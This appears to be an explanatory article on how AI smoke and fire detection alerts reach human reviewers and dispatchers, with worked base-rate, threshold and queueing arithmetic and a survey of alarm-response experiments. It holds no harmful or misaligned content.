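# Human review of AI detection alerts in emergency services, and what happens when there are too many alerts

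## How a machine detection reaches a person who can act

Fire, police and ambulance services have traditionally learned of emergencies from people, such as callers, patrols and lookouts in towers. Many now also receive alerts from detectors. A detector is software that examines images, sound or speech for signs of a possible emergency, and an alert is a message from it that asks a person to look or act. Detectors are used to find smoke on hillsides, gunfire in streets and signs of cardiac arrest in emergency calls. Services usually want a person to confirm an alert before a crew leaves the station. How well that works depends a good deal on how many alerts the person gets, how many are real, and what other work they have at the time.

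Emergency services buy detectors to gain time. Ordinarily, the response to a wildfire starts with a witness. Utah's state forester, Jamie Barnes, said in WNYC's *How AI is helping fight wildfires* that somebody calls 911 or the wildland dispatch line, dispatchers send people to check the smoke, and more crews follow if the fire is large. This works near towns but much less well where few people live. Lookout towers cover some of these areas, but Forestry Corporation NSW, which manages state forests in New South Wales, cannot staff its towers around the clock, and some weather makes them unsafe to occupy, according to Countryman's *Why AI-powered cameras are watching Australian forests*. A fire can outgrow the first crew very quickly. Falko Kuester, an engineering professor at the University of California San Diego, told the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) that camera footage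 of the 2020 Apple Fire in Southern California showed it growing from onset to full-blown disaster within 40 minutes.

### One alert from camera to crew

On a March afternoon in 2026, a detector flagged what looked like smoke on a camera feed from Arizona's Coconino National Forest. Human analysts confirmed that it was not cloud or dust, then alerted the state's forest service and Arizona Public Service, the utility that had installed the camera. Crews contained what became the Diamond Fire before it grew past seven acres. *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, describes the incident. Pano AI, a Californian company founded in 2020, supplies the utility's system, which is convenient for following an alert through each stage.

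The process starts at a camera station, which has two cameras on a tower or hilltop and produces a full panorama every minute, according to Pano AI's product description, *Pano Rapid Detect*. That makes 1,440 panoramas a day per station, nearly all of which show no fire. The cameras need a line of sight, so smoke from a valley has to rise above the ridge before any software can detect it.

The images go to remote servers, where models check them for smoke. NVIDIA's *Wildfire Prevention*, a blog post from the company whose chips run the models, lists one model for daytime smoke, one for near-infrared images at night and one for satellite data. A model of this type typically scores how closely a patch of image resembles smoke, and the detector raises an alert when the score is above a set threshold. Countryman's *AI cameras spotted more than 1000 bushfires over summer* reports that Pano AI's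 system alerts emergency services only when its confidence is high.

Someone has to choose the detector's alert threshold, and no person reviews anything that scores below it. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the detector flags. It also lets through more false alarms, which tends to lower the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are real emergencies. The positive predictive value also depends on the base rate, which is how often real emergencies occur among everything the detector examines.

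An alert needs to include the fire's location as well as an image. A single camera gives only a bearing, or direction, so the distance has to be estimated. If a second camera sees the same smoke, the point where the two bearings cross gives the coordinates. At a range of 20 kilometres, an error of one degree shifts the location by about 350 metres, which can put it on the wrong side of a creek.

The alert then goes to a reviewer, the first person to look at it, who passes it on or dismisses it. Pano AI's reviewers can zoom in and play the recent images as a time-lapse, which shows movement. This helps because a single frame can mislead. In *AI Camera Technology for Bushfire Detection*, Mike Lawson (2024), chief operating officer of the Australian forest manager SFM, gives the example of farmers spreading lime. The dust can look like smoke in one frame, but over several frames it stays thin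 and white, drifts sideways and soon disperses.

If the reviewer passes the alert on, it reaches someone with the authority to send help. In a control centre this is the dispatcher, who chooses and sends the crews. Elsewhere it is the duty officer, an on-call fire, police or land-agency officer who decides how to respond. A crew then drives or flies to the coordinates and finds a fire, a farmer burning with a permit, or nothing.

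The last stage is recording the outcome. Lawson describes reviewers marking false alarms so that engineers can use them to train the software to stop alerting on fixed industrial sources such as factories. When a vendor's reviewer dismisses an alert, the fire service never receives it, so the service counts fewer false alarms than the detector produces. Missed fires are even harder to count, because they enter the record only if a caller, a lookout or a pilot reports them and somebody later compares those reports with the detector's alerts.

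### What the human check decides

In all of these stages, the crew stays where it is until a person approves the response. This design is called human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. For example, a smoke detection system might send the nearest engine automatically and give a dispatcher sixty seconds to cancel. The two designs produce much the same result while the dispatcher is paying attention. If the dispatcher is on the phone and misses the alert, the human-in-the-loop system sends nobody, while the human-on-the-loop system sends an engine whether or not there is a fire.

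The wildfire services described here still use the first design to dispatch crews, but equipment makers are interested in going further. Lawson's list of coming features includes drones stationed at the camera site and the autonomous launch of drones for a first attack on the fire. If a drone took off without waiting for approval, the opening minutes of the response would follow the second design.

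The reasons for having a person check detections are fairly practical. Neal Driscoll, who founded the Californian camera network ALERTCalifornia, told the Associated Press that human intervention keeps the risk of false alarms low and also improves the software. In the same report, Patrick Roberts of the research group RAND said that false alarms take up time and attention. In Canberra, where most rural firefighters are volunteers, the ACT Emergency Services Agency's *Canberra's bushfire safety enhanced by emerging technology* lists fewer unnecessary callouts among the benefits of letting an operator look first.

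But "human review" is a loose phrase, and it covers at least four decisions:

1. Is it smoke?
2. Is it an unwanted fire?
3. Should anyone go?
4. How many?

Confirming that an alert shows real smoke takes good images and a trained eye, and the reviewer can be in another country. The image usually isn't enough to decide whether the smoke needs a response. Smoke from a permitted burn can look the same as smoke from a wildfire, and telling them apart takes a list of permits, a phone call or knowledge of who is burning what that week. A correct detection that needs no response is called a nuisance alert.

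Lawson's employer belongs to the Green Triangle Fire Alliance, a group of plantation owners on the border of South Australia and Victoria. Its Pano AI cameras had human reviewers from the start. When the planned burns of autumn 2024 began, the alerts were accurate, but there were so many that recipients had trouble picking out the unplanned fires. In the slides, Lawson calls this "message fatigue". The usual term is alert fatigue, meaning slower, weaker or absent response to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action. The reviewers had correctly confirmed the fires but left recipients to work out which ones needed action. This increased the alert load, which is the number of alerts a person or crew must handle in a given time and the work each one takes. Lawson lists two planned features that bear directly on which alerts need action: a map layer of burn permits and a way to restrict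 alerts by area.

Whether to send anyone is a judgment about risk and resources. Roberts said that even after a correct detection, someone must still decide whether to send help at once or monitor, where to send it, and whether to consider evacuation. How many people to send depends on details that a zoom lens can sometimes show. Andrew Beer, a fire tower operator in Canberra, described using the cameras to judge a fire's size and type, and how hard it will be to reach, before a truck leaves.

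Vendors sometimes make part of a decision that an agency would expect to make itself. EPRI, the research institute of the American electricity industry, described pilots in 2021 in which Pano AI's centre confirmed the smoke and also validated "each incident and its risk" before issuing alerts. A reviewer who assesses risk has begun to answer the third question for the agency, which may think it is still doing so itself.

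### When the vendor's analysts look first

With its standard service, Pano AI promises that its own staff will review every detection before it reaches the customer. They do this at the company's Pano Intelligence Center, which runs around the clock. Once an analyst confirms an incident, all the response partners get an email or text message at the same time, and they can open a shared web page with the live images, the location, the weather and other map layers.

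In Arizona the customer gets a text that reads "PANO ALERTS", and local agencies decide how to respond, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *On the watch for Arizona wildfires*. The state's Department of Forestry and Fire Management also shows the live feeds on the walls of its Phoenix dispatch centre, so its staff can look for themselves. In South Australia, a Pano AI analyst also validates the detection before notifications go to the Green Triangle Fire Alliance and the Country Fire Service, the state's rural fire agency, according to the Premier of South Australia's *AI bushfire detection network ready for SA's bushfire season*. When the state switched on another camera near Adelaide ahead of the 2026–27 season, the primary industries department's *AI-powered bushfire detection system switched on ahead of fire danger season* again listed human verification as part of the system.

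The agency gets a first check from analysts whose job is checking detections and who do not also answer emergency calls. But these analysts serve many customers at once. EPRI counted 23 Pano AI stations in the western United States in 2021, and by early 2026 the company had more than 100 cameras in Australia alone. Hot, windy weather or a burning season can affect several customers' territory on the same day, so the analysts are probably busiest when each customer most needs a quick answer. Pano AI's product description gives no figures for the number of analysts on shift or the number of detections each one handles.

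An alert on this route can go unanswered by the analyst or by the agencies. If the analyst is slow, the fire service doesn't know there is an alert. If the analyst is quick but the agencies are slow, the message is already on many phones, so somebody will probably read it, but it isn't clear who is responsible for acting on it. The product description doesn't include a reminder or follow-up call for an alert that nobody acknowledges, though individual contracts may well do so.

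Prior screening can also change how the next person behaves. A duty officer who receives only confirmed alerts has some reason to believe them and less reason to check them carefully. The officer is then trusting both the software and a reviewer they don't know. Psychologists call it automation complacency when people check a system too little because it has usually been right. They call it automation bias when people accept a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, instead of examining the evidence themselves.

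The agency also rents the first check. The Associated Press reported that Pano AI charges around $50,000 per camera per year, including the round-the-clock centre. The Green Triangle alliance's current camera contract ends on 30 June 2027, and Australian Tenders' *Fire management camera system* (2026) shows that the alliance invited proposals for a system in May 2026. A new supplier could use different reviewers or have none.

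### When the control room checks its own alerts

California's state fire agency, Cal Fire, checks alerts itself. It uses ALERTCalifornia, a network of about 1,240 cameras that Driscoll and colleagues built at the University of California San Diego. According to WSOC-TV's *AI technology helps firefighters detect wildfires before 911 calls* (2026), the software processes the camera images and helps pinpoint the coordinates of a new fire. Staff then judge the alert in the command centres from which Cal Fire sends its engines and aircraft, so the reviewer and the dispatcher may be the same person or sit a few desks apart.

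This shortens the chain and gives the reviewer information that a distant analyst lacks: knowledge of the district, the day's burn permits, radio traffic, and incoming calls about the same smoke. It also means that the reviewer has other work to do. Brent Pascua, a Cal Fire battalion chief, told the Associated Press that crews have often started out before anyone called 911, and that in a few cases they put the fire out and never received a call. In those cases there was no caller to question, so the person at the screen had only the images to go on.

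Dispatchers in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco, could not keep a constant watch on wildfire cameras while doing their other work. After the destructive Tubbs Fire of 2017, local agencies put up tower cameras as part of an earlier network, ALERTWildfire. The pictures went to a wall of monitors at REDCOM, the county's dispatch centre for fire and ambulance crews, where dispatchers tried to watch them while taking 911 calls. "You can't really have somebody staring at that wall all day and all night," Sam Wallis, the county's community alert and warning manager, said in Scientific American's *AI Could Spot Wildfires Faster Than Humans*. In Route Fifty's *AI sifts through video data to spot fires*, he said that most of the time the dispatchers were not looking at the screen, because they had phones to answer and crews to send. They could consult the cameras once a call had come in, but nobody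 was reliably watching for new fires.

In 2021 the county added a detector from Alchera, a South Korean company. Alchera's software analysed video from 25 cameras. When it detected smoke, an Alchera employee verified the detection, and an alarm then sounded at REDCOM. Dispatchers looked at the area through at least two cameras to pinpoint the location, then sent crews. Alchera had taken over the first human check from the county's dispatch centre, and the dispatchers now made the second.

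Compliance means acting when the system alerts, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. Sonoma wanted both. It needed its dispatchers to turn to the cameras when the alarm sounded and to be able to ignore the camera wall for the rest of the shift. They were mostly ignoring it already.

The system went live in March, when vineyards and farms burn their cuttings under permit, and it produced 18 fire alerts on the first day. For each one, a dispatcher had to leave other work, compare two camera views and find out whether somebody had a permit. "It really quickly overwhelmed us," said Wallis, who attributed this to how effective the detector had been. The Alchera employee's check did not prevent the overload, because the employee checked only for smoke and the smoke was real. Wallis put the system on hold and restarted it on 1 May, when the county no longer authorised burns.

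REDCOM's director, KT McNulty, told Scientific American that the developers had added audible alerts and a dashboard, so dispatchers no longer had to be facing the screen to notice an alert. Copies of each alert also went to about 32 email addresses and phone numbers at fire departments, the county's emergency management department and Cal Fire. Only the dispatchers could act on an alert, however, so a fire captain who saw the email but no response would presumably have had to contact the same busy dispatch room.

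### When officers get a text message

A service can also skip the control room and send the alert straight to officers in the field. The Green Triangle growers tried this in 2020, before they settled on Pano AI, with a single FireHawk camera. Its software sent alerts to fire managers' mobile phones when it first identified smoke, according to Triple M's *HI-Tech Camera To Enhance Green Triangle Fire Management*. FireHawk's project manager said that the system would keep cross hairs on the spot until an operator cleared it. An unanswered alert therefore stayed visible to anyone who opened the application.

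Western Australia's Department of Biodiversity, Conservation and Attractions is running a trial of AI smoke detection cameras with the state's Forest Products Commission. SEN News' *WA Seeks Smoke Detection Camera Trial* reported that the department had advertised for a contractor to run a one-year operational trial. Four cameras now stand on existing lookout towers near Manjimup, Kirup, Collie and Nannup, in the state's southwest forests. When the system detects possible smoke, officers receive a text message with an image and GPS coordinates, and they investigate. Head Topics' *AI Smoke Detection Cameras Launch Trial in WA Southwest*, which summarizes an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report, attributes this description to Peter Gibson, an official on the project.

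In the Western Australian trial, an analyst at the supplier, Pano AI, most likely sees each alert before the duty officer does, although the summary implies that officers see it first. Pano AI's standard service has an analyst review every detection before any text goes out. The summary doesn't mention analysts, but short accounts of these systems often leave them out. Scientific American described Sonoma's system as alerting the dispatch centre directly, although Route Fifty's article on the same system describes an Alchera employee in between. A City of Austin press release likewise describes Pano AI's system as "automatically" alerting the city's electric utility and fire departments. Nothing that the two agencies or Pano AI have said about the trial confirms or rules out a review by an analyst, and a custom arrangement is possible.

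If analysts screen the alerts, an officer can treat a text as a second opinion on the smoke and turn to questions of permits and response. If they don't, the officer also has to do the Pano AI analyst's work on a phone, which is feasible up to a point. Forest managers in Tasmania also use Pano AI. ABC News' *AI Cameras Deployed for Bushfire Detection in Tasmania, Replacing Fire Spotters* (2024) describes how one of them receives a text and an email, opens a link, takes control of the camera and zooms in.

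Unlike a dispatcher, an officer on call has no console and often no colleague in the room. The officer may be driving, asleep, out of mobile coverage or already at another fire. Gibson's account doesn't mention a deadline for answering or a second person to try. It does say that the agencies are keeping their older detection network of nine staffed towers and a fleet of surveillance aircraft, which may still find a fire during the day if a text goes unread. The towers and aircraft work mainly in daylight, though, so no tower lookout would back up an officer who slept through a text at two in the morning. Gibson named night-time cover as one of the gaps the cameras could fill.

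## What the arithmetic of rare events predicts

On an ordinary day, nearly every camera image shows no new fire. A detector therefore has an enormous number of chances to raise a false alarm and very few to raise a true one, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the problem with a medical test. The test is right for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who don't, and one person in 10,000 has it. Among a million people, 100 are ill, and 99 of them test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook the base rate, which is the share of people who have the disease.

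Bayes' rule gives the general form:

positive predictive value = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here s is the sensitivity, b is the base rate, and f is the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. When emergencies are rare, 1 − b is almost 1, so most alerts are real only if f is smaller than s × b. This is a very demanding standard when b is one in 100,000.

Axelsson studied software that detects break-ins on computer networks. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 belonged to intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, a detector that caught only 70% of intrusions would still have 58% real alarms. He concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of such a system much more than missed intrusions do. Collision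 warnings in cars have the same problem. According to *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, a sensitive system with a low false positive rate can still be wrong most of the times it sounds, because collisions are rare.

A claim of "99% accuracy" is of little use to a fire chief. As *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out, a model can reach 99% accuracy on rare events without detecting any of them, by answering "no" every time.

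### Seven million images a day

*The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026) reports that the software on California's ALERTCalifornia network processes more than 7 million images a day from nearly 1,300 cameras. Microsoft, which published the article, helped develop the software. If the software wrongly flagged one image in 10,000, it would produce about 700 false flags a day, compared with about 7 if it wrongly flagged one in a million.

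For comparison, a Cal Fire official said in Interlochen Public Radio's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that the cameras detected 915 fires in 2025 before the public reported them, or about 2.5 a day. Even at one false flag per million images, false flags would outnumber these early detections by nearly three to one. This slightly overstates the proportion of false flags, because the 915 excludes any fires the cameras detected after someone had reported them.

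Error rates this low are also difficult to measure. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 112 camera frames with wildfire smoke and 112 without. The models found between 51% and 64% of the smoke frames and wrongly flagged between 0 and 2.4% of the clear ones. At 2.4%, 7 million images a day would produce 168,000 false flags. The models that made no false alarms may have a far lower true rate, but 112 clear frames are too few to rule out a rate of about 3%. Distinguishing a rate of one in 10,000 from one in a million would take at least tens of thousands of clear frames.

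A single alert can also combine flags from many images. Driscoll told The Malibu Times that ALERTCalifornia's cameras make a full sweep about every two minutes and take 12 frames each time. A single plume or cloud can therefore appear in dozens of frames within an hour, and software has to merge the resulting flags before anyone sees them. The number of false alerts per camera per day is more useful for staffing. If each of the 700 false flags became a separate alert, 1,300 cameras would average about 0.5 each.

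A working prototype came close to this rate. Govil, Welch and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning*, ran a smoke detector on 65 cameras in Southern California for nine days in October 2019. The software cut each image into small overlapping squares and gave each square a smoke score from 0 to 1. Of about 13.6 million squares from 184,160 images, 5,273 scored above 0.5. Further filtering and merging of repeat detections reduced these to 494 notifications. Volunteers from a fire lookout association reviewed them and found smoke from real fires in 103. The other 391 were false alarms, mostly set off by clouds, at an average of 0.66 per camera per day.

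On single squares held back from training, the same model was 99.67% accurate. Yet 79% of its notifications were false.

### An invented district

A hypothetical district with round figures makes the effect on staff easier to follow. It has 40 cameras, and each produces 0.5 false alerts a day. A fire visible to the cameras starts every five days on average, and the detector flags 90% of these fires.

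The district gets 40 × 0.5 = 20 false alerts a day and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 true ones. The positive predictive value is 0.18 / 20.18, or just under 0.9%. A reviewer will see about 111 false alerts for every true one, and will go five or six days on average between true ones.

Better sensitivity barely raises the share of alerts that are real. If the detector found every fire, that share would rise from 0.9% to 1%. If it kept its sensitivity of 0.9 but produced half as many false alerts, the share would roughly double, to 1.8%.

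The district's false alarm rate is slightly lower than the Californian prototype's, but a larger share of the prototype's notifications, 21%, were real because its base rate was higher. Govil and colleagues had about 11 real notifications a day because they ran their test in a dangerous fire season, with several days of dry Santa Ana winds, and sometimes more than one camera reported the same fire. An agency using the same software in a quiet, damp district, or through the winter, should expect a much lower share of real alerts than the published figure.

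Now suppose the district adds a reviewer, who passes on 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones. The duty officers now receive 1 false alert a day instead of 20, and 0.162 true ones. Over a year, the totals look like this:

| In the invented district, per year | False alerts | Real fires | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by the detector | 7,300 | 66 | 0.9% |
| Passed on by the reviewer | 365 | 59 | 14% |

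The reviewer has removed 95% of the false alerts, which helps the officers greatly. Even so, about six of every seven alerts the reviewer confirms are false, so an officer who assumes a confirmed alert is probably a fire will usually be wrong.

Human review also lowers overall sensitivity, from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Of the 73 visible fires in a year, the detector misses about 7 and the reviewer dismisses about 7 more. Callers will report many of these fires anyway, so the delay may be only a few minutes. It will be longer for a fire that starts at night in an uninhabited valley.

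The invented district has no permitted burns. If it had a burning season like Sonoma County's, a reviewer who checked only for smoke would forward nearly all of the alerts those burns caused, and an even smaller share of the alerts officers receive would be useful.

### Where to set the threshold

If 20 false alerts a day are too many, an agency can ask for a higher threshold, but it will then miss more fires. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses glaucoma as an example. Eyes with glaucoma tend to have higher pressure than healthy eyes, but the two ranges overlap. A doctor who treats every eye above a certain pressure will treat some healthy eyes, miss some diseased ones, or both.

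Smoke scores overlap in the same way. On a graph, they form two humps, with clear images on the left and smoky images on the right. The threshold is a vertical line through them. The share of the smoky hump to the right of the line is the sensitivity, and the share of the clear hump to the right of it is the false positive rate. Both increase as the line moves left and decrease as it moves right.

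The trade is worse when the humps are closer together. Psychologists measure the distance between them in standard deviations and call it d′ ("d-prime"). Scurich, John and Burns (2022), in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, report that common diagnostic tests typically have a d′ between 1 and 2. At a d′ of 1, a screener who holds false positives to 1% will miss about 90% of real cases. If smoke scores followed bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of smoky images while flagging only one clear image in 10,000 would require a d′ of about 5.

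In *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), stricter filters cut the false alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9% on 4,306 still images from D-Fire, a public collection of fire and smoke pictures, but sensitivity fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. On video, the same system could wait for consistent results across several frames before it raised an alarm. False alarms then fell from 52% to 4% of the clips without fire, and the system still caught 23 of the 24 clips with fire. The test had only 49 clips, but the reason for the improvement is clear enough. The extra frames gave the system new evidence to distinguish fire from other scenes, while a stricter threshold only changes how much evidence it needs to raise an alarm.

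The threshold can vary by place and time of day. Govil and colleagues noticed that parts of some images scored high at the same time each day, probably because of fog, haze or the sun's reflection. For each square of an image, their software took the highest score from around the same hour over the previous three days and set the threshold halfway between that score and 1, so a square that had reached 0.4 needed 0.7 to raise an alert. This removed 30% of the false positives, but presumably it also made the detector slower to flag real fires in squares that had recently scored high at that hour.

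There is a formula for the best threshold. In its short form, which Scurich and colleagues use, it is:

S = (probability of no fire / probability of fire) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fire)

S is a likelihood ratio, the number of times more common a score must be among fires than among harmless scenes before an alert is worth raising. S rises when fires are rarer, so an alert should require stronger evidence, and falls when a miss would do more harm. The fuller version in Swets and colleagues adds the benefit of correctly staying silent to the harm of a false alarm, and the benefit of a correct alert to the harm of a miss.

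In the invented district, the reviewer dismisses 19 false alerts a day and 0.018 real ones, or one real fire for about every 1,056 false alerts. If missing a fire does more than 1,056 times as much harm as disturbing an officer for nothing, then by the formula the district should send officers every alert and do without the reviewer. A fire that reaches houses could easily do more harm than that. But few officers would want 20 messages a day with a real fire in them once or twice a week. The formula counts the twentieth false alarm of the day as no more harmful than the first, and it leaves out any harm that false alarms do to the way officers treat the next real alert.

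The formula also can't determine how to weigh one kind of error against the other. Scurich and colleagues call the acceptable trade-off between the two a subjective value judgment, and they note that current screening practice already involves unstated assumptions about it. Likewise, a vendor that sets the threshold for fire detection has in effect decided how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one fire, whether or not the fire service has discussed it.

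Raising the threshold also brings diminishing returns. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models systems that flag a person after a certain number of suspicious matches. As the required number rises, false positives fall quickly at first, while the number of real cases caught hardly changes. Beyond a certain point, the system starts to miss more real cases, and the positive predictive value improves more slowly or levels off.

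### Choosing a threshold by the fires it misses

Developers often skip all of this and use a round number such as 0.25 or 0.5 as the threshold. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, November 2026) tested two publicly available detectors on the D-Fire images. At a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. The meaning of a 0.5 score varies from one detector to the next, and it is not a 50% probability of fire.

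Sandireddy instead starts from the miss rate that the user will accept. He took about 1,150 images, half of those known to contain fire or smoke, and ranked them by score. For a 5% miss rate, he set the threshold at roughly the 57th lowest score, so that about 5% of the images fell below it. He then tested the threshold on the other half, and repeated the procedure with 200 random splits. On average, both detectors met the 95% detection target. With the usual scoring rule, which takes the highest score anywhere in the image, the thresholds were about 0.28 for one detector and 0.42 for the other.

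The 95% detection rate was for all the images together. Both detectors caught more than 99% of the images with both flames and smoke, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of those with smoke alone. The lower rate on smoke alone is a serious weakness for wildfire cameras, because a distant camera will usually pick up smoke well before any flame is visible.

Stricter targets for the miss rate led to many more false alarms. The detectors wrongly flagged 1.2% to 3.0% of images without fire or smoke at a 5% miss rate, and 6.7% to 21.9% at a 1% miss rate. Some of the missed images scored zero, so no useful threshold could have caught them. Sandireddy also cautions that the method relies on new images resembling the ones used to set the threshold, which they may not after a change of camera, scene or weather.

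Even the lowest of these false alarm rates, 1.2%, would produce about 17 false flags a day at a station that takes 1,440 panoramas daily. The true number would probably be lower, because many of D-Fire's clear images show scenes that are easily mistaken for fire, and merging would reduce it further.

### Waiting for the reviewer

Each alert also takes up some of the reviewer's time, and alerts that arrive while the reviewer is busy have to wait. The simplest model of this is a queue with a single server:

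average wait = average time per check × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The symbol ρ (rho) is the share of the reviewer's time spent checking alerts. If a check takes two minutes on average, the reviewer can handle 30 an hour. At 20 alerts an hour, ρ is two-thirds and the average wait before a check begins is 4 minutes. At 28 an hour, ρ is 0.93 and the average wait is 28 minutes, so a 40% increase in alerts makes the wait seven times as long. At 30 an hour or more, the queue keeps growing for as long as that rate lasts.

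Some alerts wait much longer than the average. At 20 alerts an hour, about one in eight waits more than ten minutes, and at 28 an hour, two in three do.

The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently, at random moments and at a steady average rate, which lasts long enough for the queue to settle. It also assumes that check times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones, that one reviewer takes the alerts in order and has no other work, and that no alert expires. Some of these assumptions make the predicted waits too long. If every check took exactly two minutes, the average waits would halve, to 2 and 14 minutes.

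The assumption that the reviewer has no other work has the opposite effect. It makes delays look shorter than they would be, particularly when the reviewer is a dispatcher who also answers emergency calls. Suppose that calls take up half of a dispatcher's time and always come first, even if the dispatcher has to interrupt a check. If calls and checks both average two minutes and 10 alerts arrive each hour, the average time from an alert's arrival to a decision would be 24 minutes, compared with 3 minutes if a reviewer with no other work handled the same alerts.

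### Dust, fog and lightning

These formulas predict almost no queue in the invented district. Its twenty alerts a day take a total of 40 minutes to check. If they arrived at random around the clock, the average wait would be a few seconds.

In practice, the alerts would often arrive together because the cameras share the same weather. Morning fog can set off a dozen cameras within minutes, and blowing dust can cross one view after another. ALERTCalifornia says its cameras can see up to 60 miles on a clear day, so several may pick up the same plume or dust cloud. Lightning can also set off many alerts, but these may all be real. One storm can start many fires in an afternoon, and each needs its own decision.

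Emergency calls already arrive in bursts. L'Ecuyer, Gustavsson and Olsson (2018), in *Modeling Bursts in the Arrival Process to an Emergency Call Center*, studied six months of calls to Sweden's 112 number. They found 984 events, such as fires and accidents, that each produced at least five calls. Of these, 155 produced 15 or more, averaging about 24. Some events brought in over 40 calls in less than two minutes. The researchers call the usual staffing formulas, which assume a constant arrival rate and exponentially distributed call times, unrealistic for such centres, and they recommend simulation instead.

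A burst of alerts can cause a long delay even in a service that is nearly idle on average. If dust sets off ten of the invented district's cameras in the same minute, and a real fire triggers an eleventh, the reviewer will reach the fire after about 20 minutes, half the time the Apple Fire took to become a disaster. Strong wind raises dust and also spreads fire, so the longest queues may well form on the days when a delay matters most. If the fire is visible from a road, people will also be calling to report it.

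The invented reviewer is also unrealistically consistent, passing 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones on every shift and averaging two minutes a check whether one alert is waiting or thirty. A real reviewer with a long queue might hurry, or start dismissing anything that looks like an earlier false alert caused by fog. Axelsson believed that if few alarms were real, a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all of them, even with time to investigate each one, but he had no measurements of this. If the reviewer's pass rate for real fires fell from 90% to 60%, the district's overall sensitivity would drop from 0.81 to 0.54 with no change in the software. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how a change in the reviewer's behaviour would affect the number of missed fires, but predicting that change requires experiments on people.

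## Experiments on how people respond to alarms that are often false

Axelsson predicted that a security officer would learn to ignore an alarm that was usually false. This is a version of the "cry-wolf" effect, which psychologists have studied in the laboratory for decades. They typically give students an unreliable alarm and some other work at the same time, then measure how many alarms the students answer and how quickly. Many students ignore a lot of alarms, but far fewer do so when they can check an alarm themselves and have time to.

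### Distrust, overload and tiredness

Showing that alert fatigue caused a slow response requires a comparison, because the officer may always have been slow. Researchers can compare responses to similar alerts before and after a run of needless ones, or between people who have had many needless alerts and people who have had few.

In practice, people use the phrase for three different problems. An officer may have learned that the alerts are usually wrong, which is distrust. The officer may have more alerts and other work than there is time for, which is overload. Or the officer may be tired after a long shift or a long season. A better detector would help with distrust, but it would do little for an officer who needs sleep. The way to tell the causes apart is to change one condition and see whether the response improves:

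| Cause of the poor response | In a quiet hour | After a night's sleep | With a detector the officer knows is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Stays poor | Stays poor | Improves |
| Overload | Improves | Stays poor if the next shift is as busy | Stays poor if as many alerts arrive |
| Tiredness | Stays poor | Improves | Stays poor |

Sonoma County's trouble in March 2021 looks like overload, because the smoke was real and the dispatchers were swamped on the first day, before they had much chance to distrust the alerts. The "message fatigue" that Lawson reported among the Green Triangle growers could have been any of the three.

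### Answering some alarms and not others

In early work on the cry-wolf effect, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the threat, and found that a later threat frightened them less. He also studied whether volunteers acted to protect themselves. In one version, three successive warnings preceded the shock and people had three minutes to act. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began. For a fire service, whether an officer acts matters more than whether the officer is afraid, because a calm officer can still open the camera image.

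Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted them with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% are true, a person who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 75% of the time. A person who answers a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75) and still misses three-quarters of the real emergencies.

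*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. About six containers went past each minute, and a red light came on when an automatic check classified one as faulty. The students had five seconds to send the container for reworking or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. Throughout the experiments, the alarm caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, so that the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

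In the version where students could not check an alarm, those whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them by the second 13-minute block. Those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time answered nearly all of them. The averages closely resembled probability matching, but many individual students did not follow that pattern. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered almost every one.

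The students seem to have ignored alarms because they distrusted them, rather than because there were too many. Based on the alarm's error rates, students with the least reliable alarms would have seen about 42 per 100 containers and those with the most reliable about 73, so the group that ignored the most alarms had the fewest to deal with. Tiredness doesn't fit well either, because in the second block the students got better at the arithmetic while the groups' response rates moved further apart. Not all of the distrust came from experience, though, since the researchers had told the students how reliable the alarm was.

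### When people can check

Manzey and colleagues then let 80 other students check a container by opening a heat image. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students couldn't order chemicals. They now rarely ignored alarms. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, no student ignored more than 90% of them, and the group made the right decision on 98% of alarms.

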